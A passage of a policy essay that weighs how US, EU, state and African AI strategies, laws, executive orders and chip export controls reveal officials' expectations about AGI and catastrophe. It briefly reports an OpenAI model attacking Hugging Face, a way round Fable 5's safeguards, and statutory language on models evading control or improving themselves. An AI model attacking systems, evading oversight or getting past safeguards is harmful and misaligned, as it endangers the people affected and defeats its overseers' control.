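|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |

Ethiopia has the largest difference. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI", although his government's strategy is fairly cautious. Specialists may have written the cautious passages, perhaps borrowing from other countries' documents, while he spoke for himself. In that case, the speech is better evidence of what he expects, while the strategy is better evidence of what his specialists thought a respectable strategy should contain. The ratings are also matters of judgement. In their discussion, Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with the countries that focus much more on adoption than on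 governance, despite the rating they gave its strategy.

Some people explain the lack of attention to safety as a sensible choice by governments short of money for clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but object that disinformation and job losses are already happening, so work on safety cannot wait. Their objection is strong for near-term harms but weaker for loss of control, because, as they also argue, no national parliament can govern the longer-term risks alone. A finance minister in Benin who was convinced that an American company would lose control of its AI in 2029 could not inspect the company, restrict its chips or switch off its data centres. US officials could do all three if Congress gave them the powers, so omitting the danger from Benin's strategy is much weaker evidence of disbelief than omitting it from a US strategy would be.

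## Laws and executive orders on frontier AI

People who draft a law have to decide which harms and models it covers, what developers must do and when the duties begin, while a strategy can leave a danger vague. The drafters' choices can reveal what they expect. For example, a legislator who thinks a danger will arrive within a year has little reason to write a duty that begins in three years. The table compares two American executive orders, the EU's AI Act and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

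| | Harm covered | Models covered | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Over 10²⁶ training operations (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Report training and safety tests to the government | Early 2024; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
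| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |
| US order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Chosen after classified tests | None; access is voluntary | June 2026 |

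### Harms and thresholds

SB 53 has the most exact definition of catastrophic risk. The incident must cause enough deaths, injuries or damage, and it must involve a frontier model acting in one of several ways. The model might give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It might also carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

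SB 53's threshold of fifty deaths is far below what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe, so a legislator could vote for it while expecting nothing deadlier than a major train crash. The language about evading control is better evidence of what the legislature believed, because a legislature worried only about terrorists and hackers would not have needed it.

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered models that could evade human control through deception. The EU AI Act mentions problems of control only in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. But the Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

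Officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento therefore all took loss of control seriously enough to write it down. The drafters read each other's texts and consulted many of the same experts, so the three texts aren't independent evidence.

Most of these rules identify dangerous models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days and California's 10²⁶ in about 290. Such a threshold is sensible only if more computing tends to produce more dangerous abilities.

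When Biden signed his order, no publicly known model had reached the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. The rule was written for models that did not yet exist, which suggests that officials expected the next generation or two to be more dangerous. The high threshold also made the rule easier for companies to accept, since it covered none of their existing models.

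The EU's lower threshold doesn't show that Europeans were more worried about catastrophe. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which a model can cause even if it can't design a weapon. The threshold was also a compromise. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, while the European Parliament wanted binding duties. The next month, negotiators agreed on binding duties, with the heaviest reserved for the largest models. The result may not match what any of the parties believed about the danger.

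Penalties vary even more than thresholds. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. California's legislators can't have expected such a fine to stop a company determined to take a risk, so they were presumably relying on publicity and cooperation.

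### The American order of June 2026

The first executive order on frontier models in Trump's second term followed alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Trump was due to sign a version on May 21, 2026, and the White House had already invited AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He called off the signing amid concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed a new version in private on June 2.

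Accounts differ on how much the order changed before it was signed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to a leaked draft, while The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* called it substantially narrower than the version Trump rejected. A comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), helps explain the disagreement. It found two notable differences: the commerce secretary gained a role in consultations, and the government's early access to a model fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

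The signed order kept most of the draft's wording, but companies got the time for testing cut by two-thirds. The draft is therefore better evidence of how long security officials wanted for testing, and the signed order is better evidence of what the president would accept, though neither length of time is an estimate of how dangerous the models are.

The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or hospitals, who get early access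 to strengthen their defences. The period ends when the partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to justify a compulsory licence. Although a president has little power to create one without Congress, the drafters still chose to promise companies that the order was not a first step towards one.

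Nearly every measure in the order concerns computer security. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, look for grant money for AI that finds such flaws, and hire more specialists. Most of these tasks have deadlines of 30 or 60 days, which is quick for a government and suggests that it considers hacking urgent. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

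One section of the American order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who employ AI agents to do it. The drafters assumed that a criminal would direct the agent. SB 53, by contrast, covers a model that carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight. Under the order, there would be nobody to prosecute in that case. OpenAI disclosed a similar case the month after the order was issued, in which its model attacked Hugging Face.

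Tests of hacking ability could still help assess the risk of losing control of a model, because escape would be harder for one that can't break into computers. But they measure what a model can do on request, and a developer also needs to know what it will do without being asked.

The administration saw dangers beyond the hacking addressed in the order. The Commerce Department's budget request for 2027 had already included tests for chemical and biological threats. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum says that systems these agencies adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials evidently thought AI might be hard to control, at least when their own agencies used it.

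The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. It also points out that the order relies on existing money. The Treasury, which was to lead the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it. The lack of a request is some evidence that the response was not planned long in advance, though the budget calendar could also explain it.

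### From voluntary access to something like a licence

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), citing people familiar with the framework, that it covered only closed models, whose developers keep control of the underlying files. During the government's review, models would have to stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. These precautions suggest officials worried about theft or misuse of a model before its release.

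Excluding open models, which anyone can download, is harder to reconcile with fear of a catastrophe, because nobody can recall them after release. Officials may have thought that the most dangerous models were all closed. But they also stated that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after release, which suggests that they wanted to protect open models as well as leave them untested. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on October 13.

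Officials meanwhile treated the voluntary system as less voluntary than it was on paper. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market ten days after Trump signed the order. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

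The OpenAI case is better evidence than the Anthropic case that officials were worried. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since a dispute with the Pentagon in February, so it might have acted partly to punish the company. Officials had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, and the delay held back a product that the White House would otherwise have wanted to promote. Anyone who read only the text ruling out a licence would have underestimated how much officials were willing to intervene.

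Delaying a model's release by about 12 days suits a government that wants to patch computers before hackers can use the model. The delay would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, since that could happen before release.

The administration went back to voluntary promises in September, when six companies signed the self-policing accord. The accord called for internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) but at first set no deadlines. In early December the White House announced that each company would form a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.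 The short deadlines for companies suggest some urgency, but a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract.

### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress has passed one provision that explicitly addresses AGI. In 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a committee of senior defence officials to study AGI. His bill called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to ModernAction's *S.2604*. That December, congressional negotiators put a version into the annual defence bill, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). They renamed the committee the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

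The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, which it mentions four times. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and consider how people could override such systems. The deputy defence secretary must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the committee's mandate ends in December 2027.

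Rounds's bill is decent evidence that he thought AGI deserved senior officers' attention. The votes for the finished law are almost no evidence of what other members expected, because few would reject an annual defence act over a study committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count the act among the few bills that Congress has to pass each year. Advocacy groups also affect what stays in it. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI takes some credit for the survival of a neighbouring section on testing the Pentagon's AI models.

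Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the deadline was in April. The Pentagon didn't have to announce it, so this is only weak evidence of neglect. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the plans. The House and Senate versions of the next defence act dealt with autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' abilities, among other things.

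The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November. It said the office's mission was unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the office to share as much information with the public as it had under its old name.

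A memo by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is more informative about the Pentagon than either the committee or the new name, because in it he compared two dangers and told his staff which to accept. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo, his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, which came three weeks after the defence act became law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what people want. He may have exaggerated to hurry a slow bureaucracy, but he probably would not have written this if he expected imperfect alignment to cause a catastrophe.

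### The federal bills of 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Such bills are evidence mainly about their sponsors, because party leaders decide which bills get a vote.

The history of the FRONTIER Act shows how a bill can change without anyone's beliefs changing. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft framework that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under uniform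 national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

By December Trahan had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte was not formally supporting it. One sponsor may have cared most about a single national rulebook and the other about strict rules. If so, the July bill was a trade between them, and reading it as their shared estimate of the danger would misrepresent both sponsors' views.

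*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally.

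The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people involved in model development. Hashim and colleagues say this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors must have wanted to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Someone worried only about fraud, jobs or Chinese hackers would have no reason to write such a rule, so it is strong evidence that the sponsors think runaway improvement is possible.

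The draft is weaker evidence that its sponsors think the danger is likely. Representative Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which might suggest that the sponsors expect the danger later, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

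Timing also reduced the political risk of making these proposals. Bills that don't pass by the end of a Congress lapse, and this one ends in early January 2027. Members who announced proposals in December knew they would probably have to start again, so they could take a position without having to defend it in a vote.

Companies also draft bills, and in October Politico published a confidential one that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The draft shows what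 one company was prepared to accept from a regulator. It would be evidence of a legislator's beliefs only if that legislator introduced it, and even then the legislator might not have chosen the standard of proof.

### Delayed and weakened duties

Lawmakers can retreat from strict rules without becoming less worried about AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties and be able to shut a model down. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models but mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents. His objection to SB 1047 also applied to SB 53, so the lighter duties are a likelier reason he signed it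 than a change in how dangerous he thought AI was.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and brought much of the law into line with California's. The ban is evidence of what the legislature was willing to support in June. Its removal is weaker evidence of anyone's fears, because companies had lobbied against it and different rules in a second state would have raised their costs. The final law still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

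The duties a government delays can also suggest what it believes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, in some cases until August 2028, arguing that the technical standards were not ready. It did not propose postponing the duties for models with systemic risk, or the start of fines for breaking them. If the Commission had lost interest in catastrophic risk and only wanted to please companies, it could have proposed postponing these too. This is modest evidence that it still thought those duties worth having, though they had already been in force for three months and most leading developers had promised to follow the code of practice.

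### Why worried lawmakers might write mild rules

A mild AI law is weak evidence of mild worry if lawmakers could not have written a stronger one. American state legislators have to consider whether their laws will survive in court. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). The order also told officials to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A state legislator who feared a catastrophe might therefore choose a modest law because a judge would be less likely to strike it down.

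The June 2026 order's voluntary tests left out biological weapons and loss of control, most likely because officials were responding to Mythos, whose hacking had frightened them. Legal limits explain less about this order. They can explain why Trump did not create a licence, but he could have added both risks to the voluntary tests without any new power. Lobbying doesn't explain the omission well either, because companies mostly fought over how long the government could hold a model.

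Fear of losing to China can also produce mild rules, even from officials who expect AGI soon. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An official could hold that preference whether they expect AGI or think it is a marketing term. Strict rules can be equally ambiguous. China requires companies to get approval before offering some AI services to the public, partly to control what people can read.

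Lawmakers may also want more information before they commit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that the government can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

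A calculation with invented numbers shows how worried a legislator could be and still choose this approach. Suppose a licensing law would cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm if frontier models are dangerous. A reporting law would cost $1 billion and reveal within a year whether they are. If so, the legislature could then pass the licensing law and still prevent $90 billion of the harm. With *p* as the probability that the models are dangerous, the expected gains in billions of dollars are:

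license now = 100*p* − 20

require reports first = *p* × (90 − 20) − 1 = 70*p* − 1

Reporting first is better than doing nothing if *p* is above about 1.4%, and better than licensing now if *p* is below about 63%. A legislator who votes for reports could therefore put *p* almost anywhere in that range. If waiting a year would let half the harm happen, the upper limit falls to 27%. A reporting law is thus stronger evidence that legislators do not expect great harm in the next year or so than that they think it unlikely in the long run. However, the calculation overstates the value of reporting because it assumes that the reports settle the question, and companies may not know or disclose enough for that.

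Legislators who really wanted to learn first should respond to new evidence. Singer and colleagues point out that since SB 53 passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Proposals in Congress became stricter over the same period. The June draft would have suspended some state laws for three years, but by December three proposals would have let the government block a model and left stronger state laws in place. Public opinion and the midterm elections probably contributed to this change. Democrats wrote most of the stricter proposals and take control of Congress in January. If their leaders then bring one of these bills to a floor vote against the companies' wishes, that will be much better evidence of what they expect from AI than the drafts they released in December.

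## Export controls on chips and models

People who think Washington expects AGI often cite its restrictions on selling AI chips to China as their strongest evidence. The restrictions reduce American companies' sales, anger Beijing and give Chinese firms a reason to make their own chips. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, took a $4.5 billion charge after the government stopped it from selling one of its chips to China. A government that saw AI as just another useful technology would seem to have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

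Nvidia's shareholders bear most of that cost, though, rather than the officials who impose the controls. Officials face complaints from a powerful company and Chinese limits on minerals that American factories need. They make a more direct sacrifice when they ask Congress for money to catch smugglers, because that money could otherwise go to other programmes.

### The chip rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that regulates exports, introduced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and said it would usually refuse one. The rule applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is the number of trillions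 of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its processing performance was 4,992.

The stated reasons for the controls were mostly military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but did not give AGI as a reason for the controls.

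The threshold is better evidence of the drafters' aim. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions generally need 64-bit arithmetic, at which the A100 scores only about 1,250. The chip came under the rule because of its speed at the less precise arithmetic used to train AI. A separate provision covered supercomputers. The drafters therefore wanted to slow Chinese AI in particular, though their reason could have been drones and facial recognition.

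The law also influenced the reasons officials gave. The bureau has to justify its controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and the statute it cited for restricting Americans' work in Chinese chip factories names nuclear devices, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. An official who privately feared that China would build AGI first would still have had good reason to write about missiles. The lack of any reference to AGI is therefore only slight evidence that nobody was thinking about it.

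### What Biden officials had in mind

The evidence that the officials behind the export controls were thinking about advanced AI comes mainly from journalists and the officials' careers. Transformer, citing WIRED, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan as three people behind the controls. Matheny had researched threats to human survival at Oxford University. Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein is good evidence that by 2025 he thought transformative AI was near, but weaker evidence of what he thought in 2022, when the best public models were much less capable.

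Transformer reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, which was after the first rule. Three weeks before that rule, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. His aim could have come from a belief that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, or from ordinary worry about a military rival.

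An essay in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also describes the controls as "reportedly motivated in part" by the goal of reaching AGI before China. This isn't independent support, because Transformer based much of its article on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Both pieces argue that the AGI race with China is largely an American invention, so their writers have some reason to emphasize the idea's influence on policy. Transformer also quotes Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China", which is stronger evidence of concern about rivalry with China than of concern about AGI.

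Suppose an observer thinks there was a 60% chance that officials would issue the 2022 rule if they expected AGI within a decade, and a 30% chance if they didn't. With these invented figures, the rule would raise the observer's estimate that they expected AGI from 20% to 33%. The chance for officials who didn't expect AGI can't be very low, because the United States restricted exports of powerful computers to the Soviet Union for decades without expecting those computers to lead to AGI.

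### The diffusion rule

In October 2023 the bureau closed loopholes in the first rule, again giving military reasons, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023). Nvidia had been selling China modified chips that exchanged data more slowly than the 600-gigabyte limit, and the bureau dropped that limit from the test.

The Biden administration's most ambitious controls came on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a licensing system for chips that covered most of the world. Close allies were exempt. Many other countries received a national allocation, and the bureau would normally approve sales within that allocation and refuse sales beyond it. American companies with a general authorization to build data centres abroad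 had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country that was not a close ally.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. The restriction covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. By outside estimates, no model then on the market had reached that threshold, though xAI's Grok 3 did the next month. As with Biden's 2023 executive order, officials were writing rules for models they expected soon.

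Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. This is the strongest sign in any of the texts that officials thought frontier models would matter strategically. A government worried only about Chinese missiles would not have needed to limit chip exports to Portugal or India. But the limits would also have suited a government that wanted data centres and their jobs at home.

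The exemptions help show which danger the drafters had in mind. The rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. If a company had released an open model good enough to help a terrorist make a virus, the rule would therefore have relaxed its controls on closed models of the same ability. The control protected a lead over other countries. This suggests that officials feared losing a race more than they feared the technology in anybody's hands, although they may have exempted open models because they had no practical way to stop people from copying them.

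The stated reasons were broader than in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The bureau was cautious about the pace of progress, writing that improvements "may continue" as developers made models larger and more efficient.

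The diffusion rule is weaker evidence of what Biden's officials believed than it looks, because they would never have to deal with the lost sales or the angry allies. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, nearly four months after those officials had left, and the officials knew that the next administration could drop the rule. In 2022, by contrast, the bureau considered its chipmaking controls urgent, so it skipped the usual public comments and put the controls into effect on the day it filed them. Biden's officials then had to face complaints from industry for more than two years.

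The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American allies. The reversal is more simply explained by new officials who wanted to sell more chips than by a change in Washington's beliefs about AGI. Anyone who took the rule as proof that Washington believed in AGI would have had to conclude that this belief ended within four months.

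### Whether controls pay off only if AGI is near

Transformer argues that the case for cutting off China's chips weakens if AGI would not decide the competition between the US and China. Its reasoning is that controls work only for a limited time, because they deprive China of computing power now but also push it to build an industry that will eventually do without American chips. A government that accepts this tradeoff must expect something decisive to happen before the advantage runs out.

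An example with invented numbers makes the argument more exact. Suppose China would need 15 years to build a chip industry equal to America's if it could keep buying American chips, but only 10 if it could not. Controls would leave it with less computing power for the first ten years and more for the next five, when it would have its own factories instead of whatever American companies chose to sell it. Let *p* be the probability that decisive AI arrives in the first ten years and *q* the probability that it arrives in the next five. If the controls are worth *V* to the United States in the first case, do the same amount of harm in the second, and cost *C* in lost sales and retaliation, then:

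net gain = (*p* − *q*) × *V* − *C*

With *V* at $1 trillion and *C* at $100 billion, the controls are worthwhile only if *p* is more than ten percentage points above *q*. An official who puts *p* at 30% and *q* at 10% expects to gain $100 billion, while one who swaps those figures expects to lose $300 billion. On these assumptions, support for controls would reveal a belief that decisive AI is coming fairly soon.

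The formula leaves out every benefit except winning the race. If slower Chinese weapons development were worth $15 billion a year to the United States, ten years of it would cover the $100 billion cost even if *p* and *q* were both zero. In 2022, American officials gave this kind of benefit as their reason for the controls.

US officials also seem to have anticipated that China would try to make its own chips. The 2022 rule restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips, and the restrictions on machines took effect two weeks before those on chips. If officials thought the machine restrictions would hold Chinese factories back for decades, the controls would make sense even if they didn't expect AGI soon. China was also subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls may have sped up that industry's development by less than five years.

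The argument is therefore sound only for officials who think that controls will speed up Chinese chipmaking considerably and that the military benefits are small. An official who holds both views and still supports controls probably expects decisive AI soon. But most supporters in Congress talk as if the military benefits were large.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

After the 2023 changes, Nvidia designed a chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and sold it to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence, which led to the $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could sell China a far better chip, the H200, with 25% going to the government.

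The Bureau of Industry and Security made the second decision formal on January 15, 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews license applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table compares three Nvidia chips with these limits.

| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China under the January 2026 rule |
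|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Normally refused |

The new ceiling was more than four times the level at which the bureau had begun refusing licences in 2022. The best chips had improved even faster, so the rule kept China behind the United States while letting it have much more computing power than before.

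Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who dismissed imminent AGI, evidently didn't believe in it. But the bureau gave leadership in AI as a reason for allowing these sales, and the Biden administration had given the same reason for preventing them, so that reason doesn't show what either believed about AGI.

A president who thought the chips could decide which country dominated the century would be very unlikely to let China buy them for the revenue. If Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s at $30,000 each (both figures are invented), the government's 25% would be $3.75 billion, about 0.05% of federal spending. But he might well allow the sales to help a large American company, or to get something else from Beijing. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers were struggling to buy.

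Lutnick also gave the third explanation, that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the case more politely. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate in December 2026, lists two principles that closely fit the January rule: the world should build its AI on American technology, and America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. Nvidia would profit from both, so his testimony is poor evidence that they are right.

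The conditions in the rule suggest officials took this theory seriously. Exporters have to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before each shipment. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. This cap also limits what the government earns from its 25% share, so it would have had no reason to set the cap if it only wanted the money.

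However, dependence takes years to produce any advantage, while a Chinese company can start training models on an H200 as soon as it is installed. Officials who expected decisive AI within two years would be giving China useful computing power for influence they would gain too late. The H200 decision is moderate evidence that the officials behind it did not expect AI to decide the contest with China that soon. It is weaker evidence that they did not expect AGI itself, since an official could think AGI was close and that a lead of one chip generation was enough to get there first. It is almost no evidence of what they expected to happen in the 2030s.

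### The restriction on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. DW reported that Anthropic had released two models three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately.

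Much less is known about the department's side. Lutnick signed the letter, which cited national security authorities, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the specific concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it said amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

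Anthropic had an interest in making the danger sound small. But the restriction ended on June 30, after 18 days, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), which is sceptical of both AI safety rules and the race with China. A ban this short could mean that officials were alarmed and then learned that the problem was minor, that they waited for Anthropic to fix something serious, or that they wanted to assert their authority over a company already in dispute with the Pentagon.

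The focus on foreigners more likely reflects the limits of the Commerce Department's legal powers than concern about China. A ban on foreigners does little to stop American criminals, who can use a hacking tool just as well as foreign ones. The department had no licensing law that would let it recall a dangerous model from American customers, and ten days earlier Trump's order had promised not to create one. It did have power over exports, and export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. In 2022 the bureau had expressly exempted that kind of export from its new licence requirement for chips, but in June 2026 officials used the same idea to bar Anthropic's own staff from the company's newest models.

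The episode is good evidence that someone senior was alarmed, since the order interrupted a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used. As far as outsiders can tell, the concern was hacking, as it had been when the earlier Mythos model appeared in the spring. Nothing in either side's account was about AGI or a model escaping control.

### Smuggling and the rule of November 2026

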